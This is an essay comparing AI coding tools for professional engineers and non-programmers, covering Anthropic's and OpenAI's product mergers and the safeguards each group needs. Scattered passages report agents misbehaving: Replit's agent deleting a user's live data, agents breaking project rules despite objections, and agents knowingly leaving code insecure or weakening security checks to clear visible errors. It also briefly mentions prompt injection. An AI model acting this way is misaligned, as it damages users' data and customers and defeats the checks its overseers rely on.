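Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, argues that AI's effect on engineers depends on their position in the hierarchy. The first example is Simon Willison, who has 25 years' experience and chooses his own projects. He runs four agents at once and is worn out by about 11 in the morning, but he decides what to do with the time he saves. The second is a junior engineer in San Francisco who passes his manager's instructions to an agent and calls himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code". He worries that the next model will make his job unnecessary.

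Desikan uses the programmer Steve Yegge's phrase "AI vampire" for the question of who gets the time that agents save. An independent engineer can stop work early, while an employee may just be given more to do, and the gain would look the same in productivity figures.

He extends the argument to countries. Those who benefit tend to be senior and live in the Global North, he writes, while engineers in cities such as Bangalore owe their place in the world economy to demand for cheap code. An Indian firm that turned a London client's detailed specification into a program was supplying mostly the middle of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich. The client might now give that specification to an agent.

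Offshore engineers could plausibly lose the most, but there are reasons to doubt it. An agent costs about the same everywhere, so replacing a well-paid engineer in California saves more than replacing one in Bangalore. Indian engineers can also use agents to take on the design and testing that clients once kept in their own countries. And contract programming is common in rich countries too. About 40% of American coders work in the industry that includes most contract programming, according to Crane and Soto.

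Desikan draws on engineers' own writing, conversations with former colleagues, and more than four million posts and comments from Hacker News and Reddit. These are good sources for how people experience the change, but not for how many jobs have moved or disappeared. He also warns that Hacker News leans towards founders and senior engineers. A payroll study like the one in the United States, but of Indian software firms, would be much more informative.

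### Fewer juniors, more casual users

Hiring slowly changes which tools engineers can use, because it determines who gets trained. Today's senior engineers mostly learned to read diffs and trace faults in junior jobs. If companies keep hiring fewer 23-year-olds, fewer 35-year-olds in the late 2030s will be able to use tools built around those skills. The juniors who are hired may also learn less if agents write their code, just as participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial learned less when they used AI.

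If experts become scarce, tool makers might stop investing in controls that few customers understand, and instead build tools that explain changes to everyone in plain words. Alternatively, each remaining expert might supervise so much valuable work that companies would pay for expensive, specialised tools, even if few people used them.

People in other occupations may do more of the programming. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that this won't replace engineers, because earlier languages such as COBOL and SQL came with the same promise and skilled judgement remained scarce. Crane and Soto leave the possibility open. Such a shift would mostly not show up in employment statistics, since payroll records would still list an accountant who builds an invoice program as an accountant. So far, the number of programmers has kept growing while office workers take up coding agents, so the casual market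 seems to be expanding without shrinking the professional one.

The two markets may also overlap more. Most software engineers already work for companies whose main business isn't software, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that share could rise. An engineer employed by a chain of dental practices would spend much of the week on programs that receptionists and bookkeepers had started. If those programs were built in a beginners' product and the engineer can't open, test or repair them there, the chain will have to pay for two tools and for someone to move work between them.

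## Have tool makers built one product or two?

Tool makers have tried both. Anthropic built a separate product for people who don't program, then merged it with its chatbot. OpenAI opened its developers' tool to everyone and combined it with ChatGPT. By October 2026, both companies offered everyone much the same agent but gave programmers their own workspace.

### Anthropic's version for non-programmers

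Claude Code came out on 24 February 2025 (Willison, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). It ran in a terminal, and Anthropic expected developers to use it for coding. Developers soon used it for almost everything else too, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026). People who had never programmed also started using it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, mentions users who booked theatre tickets, filed taxes and monitored tomato plants with it.

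Running code is a way to do almost anything on a computer, so a coding agent can be used for more than programming. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), the programmer Willison called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He thought it needed an interface without a terminal and a name that wouldn't scare people away.

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 to provide both. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Nolan that his team had built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. They could work that fast because Cowork used the same foundations as Claude Code. The user picks a folder and describes a task, such as turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. The agent then makes a plan, works through it and saves the result in the folder.

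The most important addition was a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one. The agent works there with access only to the folders the user has shared, so a bad command shouldn't affect anything else. Claude Code users could also set up a sandbox, but they had to know what one was. Willison admits he often ran Claude Code with its permission checks off, which left him less protected than a beginner using Cowork.

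A virtual machine doesn't protect the files in the shared folder. At launch, Anthropic warned that Claude could delete files if told to and might misread an instruction, so it told users to be very clear. Less than two weeks later, Nolan reported that the company had added protection against deletion after a user accidentally lost some files. The protection was a better answer than the warning, since people can't write clear instructions about a danger they haven't thought of.

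Anthropic had no such fix for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a web page or document. Its help page told users to watch for suspicious actions. Willison thought this was unfair to people who don't program, and he seems right, because they have little idea what a normal action looks like.

The first version's interface also had problems. According to thezvi's *Claude Coworks*, early tester Claire Vo found that Cowork asked too often for permission to open files and showed code and technical files that could confuse its intended users. Anthropic had changed the agent's access more thoroughly than the interface.

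For most of 2026, Anthropic's desktop app had three modes: Chat, Cowork and Code. Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app* describes Cowork and Code as "both Claude Code underneath", but they differed in other ways:

| | Cowork | Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could reach | Folders the user shared | The whole file system, the terminal and development tools |
| What the user saw | A plan, its progress, the sources and the files taking shape | Diffs, commands as they ran and a version history |
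| How the user kept control | Answered questions at the start, reviewed the plan and approved significant actions | Chose between approving every change, approving only commands, or reviewing a plan first |
| Where the work happened | A contained space on the user's computer | The user's own project, or a copy in the cloud |

### OpenAI's staff wouldn't use the simpler version

OpenAI also started with the idea of two products. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, says in its *Why We Switched From Claude Code to Codex* that around the time of GPT-5, OpenAI expected people to vibe code in ChatGPT and senior engineers to use Codex. This is an outsider's interpretation of OpenAI's strategy, though Shipper reviewed its models before release and later interviewed six of the people behind Codex.

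The first new version of Codex, in May 2025, worked on an isolated computer in the cloud. It was popular inside OpenAI but not outside, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of Shipper's interviews. Developers had to spend hours recreating their software, permissions and settings in the cloud, and they couldn't correct the agent partway through a task. OpenAI's own engineers hadn't noticed the problem because they all shared a standard setup.

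The team then rebuilt the agent to run on the developer's own computer. They separated the harness, which reads files and runs commands, from the user interface, so that the same harness could later run in a terminal, a code editor, a desktop app or ChatGPT.

The Codex desktop app came out on 2 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) suggested it might appeal to people beyond the engineers who had been Codex's main users. It had no code editor, so anyone who wanted to change a line had to ask the agent. Some of the team's colleagues complained about having to write a prompt just to replace a sentence.

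OpenAI had first tested the Codex app on its own staff. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the desktop team, described the trial in an interview summarised in 机器之心's *Codex、ChatGPT为何合体？* (2026). Engineers and researchers liked the app, but people in marketing, finance, legal and almost every other department were using it too, even though it was full of code and requests to run commands. So the company put Codex's abilities into the ChatGPT app and its Atlas browser, in forms better suited to general office work, but nobody wanted to leave the Codex app for them.

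This trial is the closest thing in these product histories to a test of separate tools. People outside engineering could choose between a tool for developers and tools adapted for them, and they kept using the one for developers. But they worked at an AI company, with engineers nearby to help and plenty of free use. The alternatives may also have been less capable, and Ambrosino has an obvious interest in the story. The trial suggests that people will put up with a confusing screen to get a better agent, but not that they prefer the confusing screen.

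One of OpenAI's videographers showed what they stood to gain when he used Codex to edit the videos for the Codex app's launch, though the app had no video editing features. Codex changed the project files of his usual editing program, Premiere Pro, and when that wasn't enough, it wrote an extension that let it control the program directly. He needed a coding agent for this work, but had no use for a diff of the changes it made.

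### Five million users, then forty million

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2 June 2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as when the desktop app launched. About 20% of them, or roughly 1 million, were "knowledge workers", the company's term for office workers who aren't developers. Their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

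On 9 July OpenAI merged the Codex app with the ChatGPT desktop app. The new app has three modes: Chat for conversation, Codex for programming, and Work, a new agent that produces documents, spreadsheets, slides and simple web apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says Work has Codex technology built in. Every plan, including the free one, has all three modes. The app is called ChatGPT, but its internal identifier on a Mac still refers to Codex.

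By October, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million weekly users, according to 机器之心. That is about eight times the earlier figure, but the earlier figure covers Codex alone, so the increase doesn't mean coding grew eightfold. The merger gave ChatGPT's much larger audience access to an agent, so most of the new users probably came for office work. No breakdown shows how many of them make software.

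Ambrosino also thinks the Codex app would have failed if OpenAI had released the same design in November 2025, because the models weren't yet good enough. If he's right, the reception of any of these products depends partly on how good the models are when it is released, and an interface that people rejected in 2025 might do well now.

### What OpenAI kept for developers

The merger changed little for developers. In *After the Merger*, the developer Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that configuration files, project instructions and connections to other programs all worked as before on the command line, where many programmers still run Codex. The one command that broke was meant to open the desktop app, but it searched for the app's old name, failed to find it and downloaded a second copy.

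Developers can also set the app to open in the Codex view and keep the Codex logo as its icon. On the day of the merger, OpenAI gave the Codex view several features that only programmers would want, including a panel for reviewing pull requests and support for projects that span several repositories. It also let developers edit code inside a diff, five months after launching an app in which people could change code only by asking the agent. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the colleagues who complained about prompting for one-line changes may have been right.

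Non-programmers got a different way to release software. A new feature called Sites turns a person's work into a web app they can share with colleagues or the public through a link. Engineers can submit their changes through a pull request in the same desktop app.

### Anthropic goes from three modes to two

On 16 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it was merging Cowork with chat, which would reduce its app from three modes to two, Chat and Code (Hall, 2026, *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*). The company said people had used Cowork but found it frustrating to decide where a task belonged, and that work they started in one place didn't carry over to the other. Users now type a request, and Claude determines whether it needs a short answer or a longer piece of work.

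Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* that Claude Code "remains separate for now". The merger is therefore weak evidence that engineers and casual users can share a tool, because it joined two products that served much the same people, those who wanted help with writing, research and office work. It does show that asking people to choose between products for each task can go badly. An accountant would have the same problem if they had to decide whether an invoice program counted as "coding".

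The merged product has also moved further from Claude Code in where it runs tasks. From 6 October, new tasks on the Pro and Max plans run in the cloud, and the setting that kept them on the user's computer is removed, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Cowork Merger* (2026). On 23 October Anthropic extended the merger to Enterprise plans. On those plans, a conversation starts as a chat and moves to a computer managed by Anthropic if the task needs code or files, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). Work continues after the user closes the laptop.

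Developers disliked OpenAI's cloud version in 2025 for reasons that mostly don't apply to casual users. Someone who wants a budget report has no development setup to recreate, and may prefer that the agent's commands run on somebody else's computer. Better models probably help too. But engineers often need the agent to work with the particular tools and settings on their own machines, which is a practical difference between the two groups that has nothing to do with skill.

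Anthropic doesn't seem to have merged Claude Code since. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list no such change up to 6 November, but they omit the Enterprise merger, so they aren't complete. An update on 14 October made it easier to manage several tasks at once in Claude Code's own desktop interface, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Code Desktop Developer Anthony Morris Says He Has Left Anthropic* (2026).

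A week later, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, a new app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. This gave some users another app to choose from, five weeks after the company had stopped making people choose between chat and Cowork. Companies often launch an experiment as a separate app and merge it later if it succeeds, so the number of apps in a given month is weak evidence of what users need.

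### App builders and code editors

Lovable and Replit market to people who want a working application and may never look at its code. Cursor and GitHub Copilot started as tools for programmers, Cursor as a code editor and Copilot as autocomplete inside one. There is more evidence that each kind of tool has adopted features of the other than that any of the four has changed its audience.

Replit is the clearest case. After its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live data, Replit introduced separate databases, which were already normal for professional teams. Its customers got them without learning an engineer's interface.

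Code editors have moved towards delegating work to agents. Cursor made its agent the default in 2025. That November, Google released Antigravity, a more traditional product with a full code editor. Its release made the Codex team wonder whether leaving an editor out had been a serious mistake.

According to Nolan, Microsoft's engineers were widely using Claude Code by January 2026, and the company reportedly encouraged non-developers to try it too, even though it sells a rival product, GitHub Copilot. If so, Microsoft was content for both groups of staff to use the same tool.

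Engineers may also be relying less on the features that set their tools apart from casual users' tools. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, has described a "self-driving company" where most engineers no longer look at the code, according to Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*. But he sells a product that lets people avoid code, so his description is partly meant to promote it.

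### Other reasons to merge

Companies design products around their own needs as well as their users'. eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* reports that OpenAI executive Fidji Simo complained in an internal memo that "fragmentation has been slowing us down" and making it harder to reach the quality the company wanted. A company with one app has less to maintain. As Nolan points out, it can also keep people in the product for longer and bundle expensive features into a subscription.

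Selling to businesses also encourages tool makers to bundle their products. Since January 2026, every standard seat on Anthropic's Team plan has included Claude Code, and a month later the company introduced an Enterprise seat that covered Claude, Claude Code and Cowork. A firm can therefore buy the same seat for an accountant and an engineer, even if they use different interfaces.

Merging could also raise costs. Nolan cites a Stanford study in which agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as models used on simple chat reasoning. AI companies bill by the token, a unit of text, so mistakenly sending easy questions to the agent in a merged assistant would add to the bill. Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators an "Efficient mode" to manage usage.

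Most of these motives favour merging, so what the companies kept separate is better evidence of users' needs than what they merged. Anthropic's case is ambiguous, because Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to eWeek, and any company would hesitate to retire such a successful name. OpenAI's case is more persuasive, because it gave up the standalone Codex app but still kept a separate view for programmers.

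### Which layers came together?

Of the five layers of a coding tool, the model and the harness have come together most, and the surrounding infrastructure least:

| Layer | What the two groups share | What remains different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same leading models for coding and office work | Little |
| Harness | Codex technology in ChatGPT Work; Claude Code's foundations in Cowork | Developers can also run it from a terminal or code editor |
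| Interface | One desktop app from each company | Diffs and pull requests for developers; plans, documents and previews for others |
| Default settings and permissions | Some of the same automatic safety checks | How much the agent can reach, and how often it asks |
| Surrounding infrastructure | Accounts, billing and some administrators' controls | Repositories, local tools and code review for developers; managed cloud computers and shareable links for others |

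OpenAI had developed a separate line of models for Codex, but Thibault Sottiaux, who led Codex, told Shipper that nobody had decided to create one. It grew out of researchers' attempts to speed up their own work. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 powered both ChatGPT Work and new features in Codex.

The merged Claude asks for permission before it acts unless the user changes the setting, while Claude Code now uses an automatic check by default and interrupts less. Casual users therefore answer more permission requests than engineers do, though they are less likely to understand them. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives little reason to think that these requests protect casual users. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude's browser extension has a similar automatic check for people who choose to let Claude approve its own actions.

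## Which parts of a coding tool should differ?

Suppose a yoga teacher and an engineer at a booking company each ask a coding agent to "let customers book and pay online". The teacher has never programmed, and each of his classes has 12 places. The engineer is adding this to a system that 400 studios already use. Their agents can share a model and a harness and may write much of the same code, so any need for different tools should show up in the steps around the code. A beginners' tool may not be enough for the teacher, because he takes on some of a professional's duties as soon as a stranger pays him.

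### Deciding what to build

The request doesn't specify how late a customer can cancel or what happens when two people want the last place, so the agent has to ask or guess.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps coding agents. It turned 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, into tasks with incomplete requests. A second AI played the client and used the full requirements to answer questions. To succeed, the finished software had to pass every test. One of the weaker models, GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded on 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking questions.

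The yoga teacher would probably gain less. Some of the missing details were technical details that the tests depended on, such as the form of a program's inputs. The simulated client also already had the answers, while the teacher may never have thought about refunds.

Agents can also ask pointless questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a way to filter them out. A model writes a program for each possible answer to a question and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. The filter would keep a question about the cancellation deadline but drop one about what to call a database table. It chose questions better than rival methods with all four agents tested, but the tests used programming problems, not whole applications.

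Aporia, a tool for programmers, asks yes-or-no design questions, keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had eight students and six professional engineers do one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, with both tools running the same model. Afterwards, the participants described the rules their software followed, without looking at the code. The code contradicted 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia and 12.1% after using Claude Code. One participant believed unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open the papers the system was meant to protect.

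The teacher needs a few questions about his business, each with a sensible suggestion, such as "Customers can cancel up to 24 hours before class. Is that right?" The engineer needs the same decisions in a file that her colleagues can edit and connect to tests. Aporia's users rated the list of decisions higher (4.4 out of 5) than the tests (3.3), so engineers may also find plain statements of what the software should do useful.

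### Passwords and payment keys

To take payments, the software needs a secret key from a payment company. Anyone who has the key may be able to issue refunds or read customers' details. If the agent puts the key in the web page, any visitor can copy it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that a scan of seven early vibe-coded products found missing login checks and secrets written into the code.

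The teacher should never have to handle the key. His tool can connect to the payment company through a login screen, store the key where the agent can't access it, and send customers to the company's own payment page. An established login service can manage customers' passwords. The engineer's employer probably has its own store for secrets, with separate keys for testing and live payments. Her tool has to work with that store and show which parts of the system can use each key.

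It might seem that an engineer could take care of security by writing a better request. Deng and colleagues tested this with 70 weaknesses from their audit of vibe-coded applications. They restored each project to its state before the weakness appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times for each setup:

| Setup | Runs in which the weakness came back |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert | 25.7% |
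| Same request, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same request, with security instructions added to the harness | 11.9% |
| Same request, plus an instruction to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Same request, with a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Same request, with a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The detailed request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less judgement of its own. None of the requests mentioned the weakness being tested, so an engineer who spelled out the security requirements might get much better results. But technical detail alone clearly doesn't make the code secure. Adding "ready for production" helped as much as adding the security instructions, and a tool could add both without bothering users.

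In about a fifth of the runs where the weakness came back, the agent recognised the risk and left the code insecure anyway, often adding a warning or a comment. A warning is little use to the teacher, so his tool should refuse to publish until the agent has fixed the problem. The engineer's tool should let her overrule a false alarm, but it should record her name and reason.

### Permissions

The teacher's agent should work on a copy of the application with invented customers, and should be unable to move real money. When it needs permission, the request should describe the consequence ("This will email 140 customers") rather than the command. These requests should be rare, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

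The engineer needs to set permissions herself. She might let the agent run tests freely, make it ask before installing packages and keep it out of the live database. Her team can also write project rules for every agent to read, but Tang and colleagues found that agents sometimes broke a rule even after repeated objections. They also found that trouble in one session tended to carry over to the next on the same project. The harness therefore has to enforce a rule about live data, though rules about style can stay in a text file.

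### Testing

The teacher tries the application by booking a class with a test card, and the screen shows "Booking confirmed". Thorgeirsson and colleagues point out that software with a visible interface can be easy to judge. Payments are harder to judge because so much happens out of sight. Vir and colleagues describe a shop that displays "Discount applied!" while the total stays the same.

In FlowCheck, their tool for stating such expectations on the screen, two rules for the yoga application might be:

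**P(update price | change number of places) = 1**

**P(charge card | choose a class) = 0**

A 1 means the action must always have that effect, and a 0 means it must never have it. FlowCheck examines the possible paths through the code without running it, so it gives the same answer each time. It can't confirm what the payment company sends back, or detect a fault that depends on two things happening at once. The evaluation measured how well the checker works but did not test whether a yoga teacher would think of the right rules.

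Choosing the right check is difficult even for programmers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults passed the automatic checks, and participants fixed only 28 of these 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

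In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but a test with a $15 charge and a $15 refund would, because the balance should be zero. People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its work.

The teacher's tool should therefore choose the cases and ask him about the results: "Anna paid $15 and cancelled two days before class. She got $0 back. Is that right?" He can answer that without knowing any code. A long written summary would probably work less well. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants largely ignored GitHub Copilot's plain-language summaries and debugging instructions, even though its code often failed to produce any output.

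The engineer needs to see the tests themselves and a list of requirements that no test covers. She should also be able to write tests that the agent can't read or change. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools explain what a passed check does and doesn't establish. This would help both engineers and casual users, but the researchers haven't tested the idea.

### Review

Nobody reviews the teacher's code, and a diff wouldn't help him. His tool can have a second agent check the code for faults, then tell him what will change for customers. The engineer needs the diff, the version history and a colleague's approval.

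A diff doesn't show how a change fits into the whole system. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a live map of the project, organised by what each part does. The map highlights the parts the agent is changing, and users can click a part for details. The researchers randomly assigned 16 people with programming training or software jobs to use an agent with or without the map. Each person completed three tasks that built on one another.

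The map didn't clearly improve overall understanding. The median score on the main test was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without. Each group earned 44 points in total, but the map group earned 37 of them for knowing how parts of the system related, compared with 27 in the other group. The map group knew less about exactly where the code was. People without the map took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it kept a steady pace. These results are promising, but the study was very small and an AI model graded the test.

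All eight map users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them, and participants still wanted diffs and tests. For engineers, a map is therefore a useful addition to the diff but a poor replacement for it. The study included no complete beginners, so it can't show whether a simpler map would help the teacher. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) also says it is unclear whether chat, the usual interface for AI review, is the best one.

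Some evidence supports keeping a human colleague involved in code review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers. The AI suggestions they did adopt added more complexity to the code than the human ones did. Developers may trust colleagues more, but an engineer changing a payment system has good reason to want a second person's opinion.

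### Release

When the teacher presses "publish", the tool should provide the hosting, backups and security updates. It should also look for unfinished work. In Deng's audit, one application let people log in without checking their passwords, because the agent had put off adding the check and never did. In another, the agent saved database backups and assumed that the user would keep them private. The user uploaded them, including customers' email addresses, to a public site.

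The engineer needs to control the release. She may want to offer online payment to three studios first, watch for failures and then extend it to the other 397. Her tool has to fit the company's existing release process and record who approved the change.

### A fault a month later

One Saturday, 13 people with paid bookings arrive for a class with 12 places. Two of them pressed "Pay" at almost the same moment, and the application found the same free place for both and took both payments. The teacher couldn't have found this fault by booking places one at a time, and FlowCheck doesn't cover such faults.

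The teacher first needs to pause bookings, see who has paid and refund one customer. Ideally, he can do this with ordinary buttons that work even if the agent doesn't. Then he can describe the problem to the agent. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes testing and debugging an application this way, through a conversation in Romanian.

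The repair could create a new security weakness. Deng and colleagues traced 100 weaknesses to an agent fixing a visible error by weakening a security check. When they repeated such tasks with a short request, the weakness came back in 13 of 27 runs, the highest rate for any type they tested. The tool should therefore repeat all the earlier checks after every repair, however small.

"Undo" also needs careful design. Going back to last month's code is usually safe, but going back to last month's database would erase a month of bookings. A payment can't be undone, only refunded. The teacher needs a separate button for each, with a clear description of what he would lose.

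The engineer needs more detail. Her tool should help her find which change caused the fault, who approved it and how many of the 400 studios it affected. She can then write a test in which two customers book at once, and change the system so it reserves a place before taking payment. The company may also have to explain the failure to its customers, which is much easier with an audit record of what people and agents did.

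### What each person needs

The teacher and the engineer need many of the same safeguards. The teacher needs safe defaults, because he won't know which settings are dangerous, and he needs someone else to handle hosting and security. He can make decisions about his own business if the tool gives him checks in plain language and an easy way to undo mistakes. The engineer needs to inspect and change the safeguards, so hers have to appear as diffs, tests, version history and permissions.

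The engineer's other needs come mainly from working with colleagues. Project rules keep dozens of people and their agents consistent, while team review and audit records let the company show who decided what. She may also have one agent changing the payment page, another writing tests and a third updating the mobile app. Her tool has to give each agent its own copy of the code, show which agents are waiting for her and warn her when two have changed the same code. A teacher with one small application can mostly do without these features.

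Some goals apply to both professional engineers and casual users. Chen and colleagues recommend that agents make their work easier to follow, balance how much they do on their own and use people's effort well. A good tool would ask the teacher about refunds and the engineer about the database, because those are the questions each can answer.

### Modes that help people learn

A junior engineer also needs to get better at the job. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked the AI for explanations learned more than those who left the coding to it. A learning mode could build on this by asking the engineer to predict the cause of a bug before the agent reveals it.

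Feedback on missed faults may help too. Participants in Dissanayake's study fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks led them to the fault. Their confidence did not become a better guide to whether they were right. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

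The benefit of a warning may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak. If it holds up, learning modes should give feedback regularly rather than in a single training session. The teacher should be able to turn on a learning mode if he gets curious, but he shouldn't have to take a programming lesson to fix Saturday's bookings.

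### Three ways to arrange the tools

A company could build separate products, one product that reveals more controls when people want them, or one that adapts to the user's skill or the risk of the task. These options differ most when someone does work that doesn't match their job title.

After the double booking, the engineer might write a script to list every class with too many paid customers, run it once and delete it. Six other studios might ask to use the teacher's application. The second case is realistic because the professor in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* built her school-trips application for colleagues as well as herself.

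| Arrangement | The engineer's throwaway script | The teacher's application gains six studios |
|---|---|---|
| Separate products | The professional product may demand needless tests, while the beginners' product may not reach the company's data | He has to move the application or manage without controls he now needs |
| One product, more controls on request | She ignores the controls she doesn't need | The controls are available, but he may not know he needs them |
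| One product, adapted to the user | It may relax its checks for an expert, although the script reads customers' records | It may keep treating him as a beginner with a hobby |
| One product, adapted to the risk | It skips the tests and review but gives the script read-only access | It requires separate accounts, backups and a security check before the studios join |

One advantage of separate products is that a company that controls the hosting, login and payments can make stronger promises to beginners, who then can't switch off something important by accident. This works well until their software needs something the product doesn't support.

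Roo Code's *Two Silos* (2025) argues that a compromise interface frustrates both professionals and casual users, so both should share a core tool with a simple default for casual users and extra controls that professionals can reveal on request. The company sells a tool designed this way and offers no data. The argument is convincing for convenience but weaker for safety, because users may not look for a protection they don't know they need. Moltbook's founder, for example, had no reason to look for a setting that would have protected his users' data.

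Fawzy and colleagues recommend giving less experienced users more support, such as pointing out errors and showing when the AI is uncertain, without getting in experts' way. A tool could ask people how much explanation they want, but judging how carefully they are checking is much harder. In Dissanayake's study, confidence revealed little, and neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably identified the people who had dealt with a fault.

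A coding tool can often detect whether software takes payments, stores personal details or has users other than its maker, and whether an action is reversible. But it will miss some risks, such as a harmless-looking calculation that a firm uses to set its prices. It could also annoy engineers if its rules changed without notice, and everyone would learn to click past its warnings if too many were false alarms.

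None of these studies compared the arrangements directly. The most promising is probably a combination, where people choose how much detail they see and the risk of the task determines the minimum checks. An employer could make those checks stricter, and the tool would explain any change before it took effect. The engineer could then write her script quickly without being able to damage live data, and the teacher would get help before the other studios' customers started paying.

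### When a professional takes over

Suppose the teacher's application grows to 30 studios and he hires the engineer to maintain it. She would need the code, its history, the data and the list of decisions in formats that other tools can open.

The handover should start with a backup and a pause in new features. The engineer should then replace every key and password, since nobody can be sure where the old ones ended up. She should also check who can see what in every part of the application. Deng and colleagues describe a project in which the agent added a security check to new features but left 11 older ones unprotected. They advise treating generated applications as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users, so some of this work should have been done before the handover.

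Next, she and the teacher should go through the rules together. He might explain that a customer who sets out the mats comes free, which may appear in the code only as an unexplained exception for one email address. She can write a test for each rule before changing anything. If the application differs from his description, they have to decide which is right, because customers may already rely on the way it works. They need to do this before she can judge whether to repair the code or rewrite it.

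They also have to agree on who answers the phone when bookings fail on a Saturday. If that is now the engineer, the teacher should no longer be able to publish changes by himself. A shared tool would let him keep describing changes in his chat window and would send them to her as diffs with test results. He should stay involved, because one meeting is unlikely to uncover everything he knows. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later.
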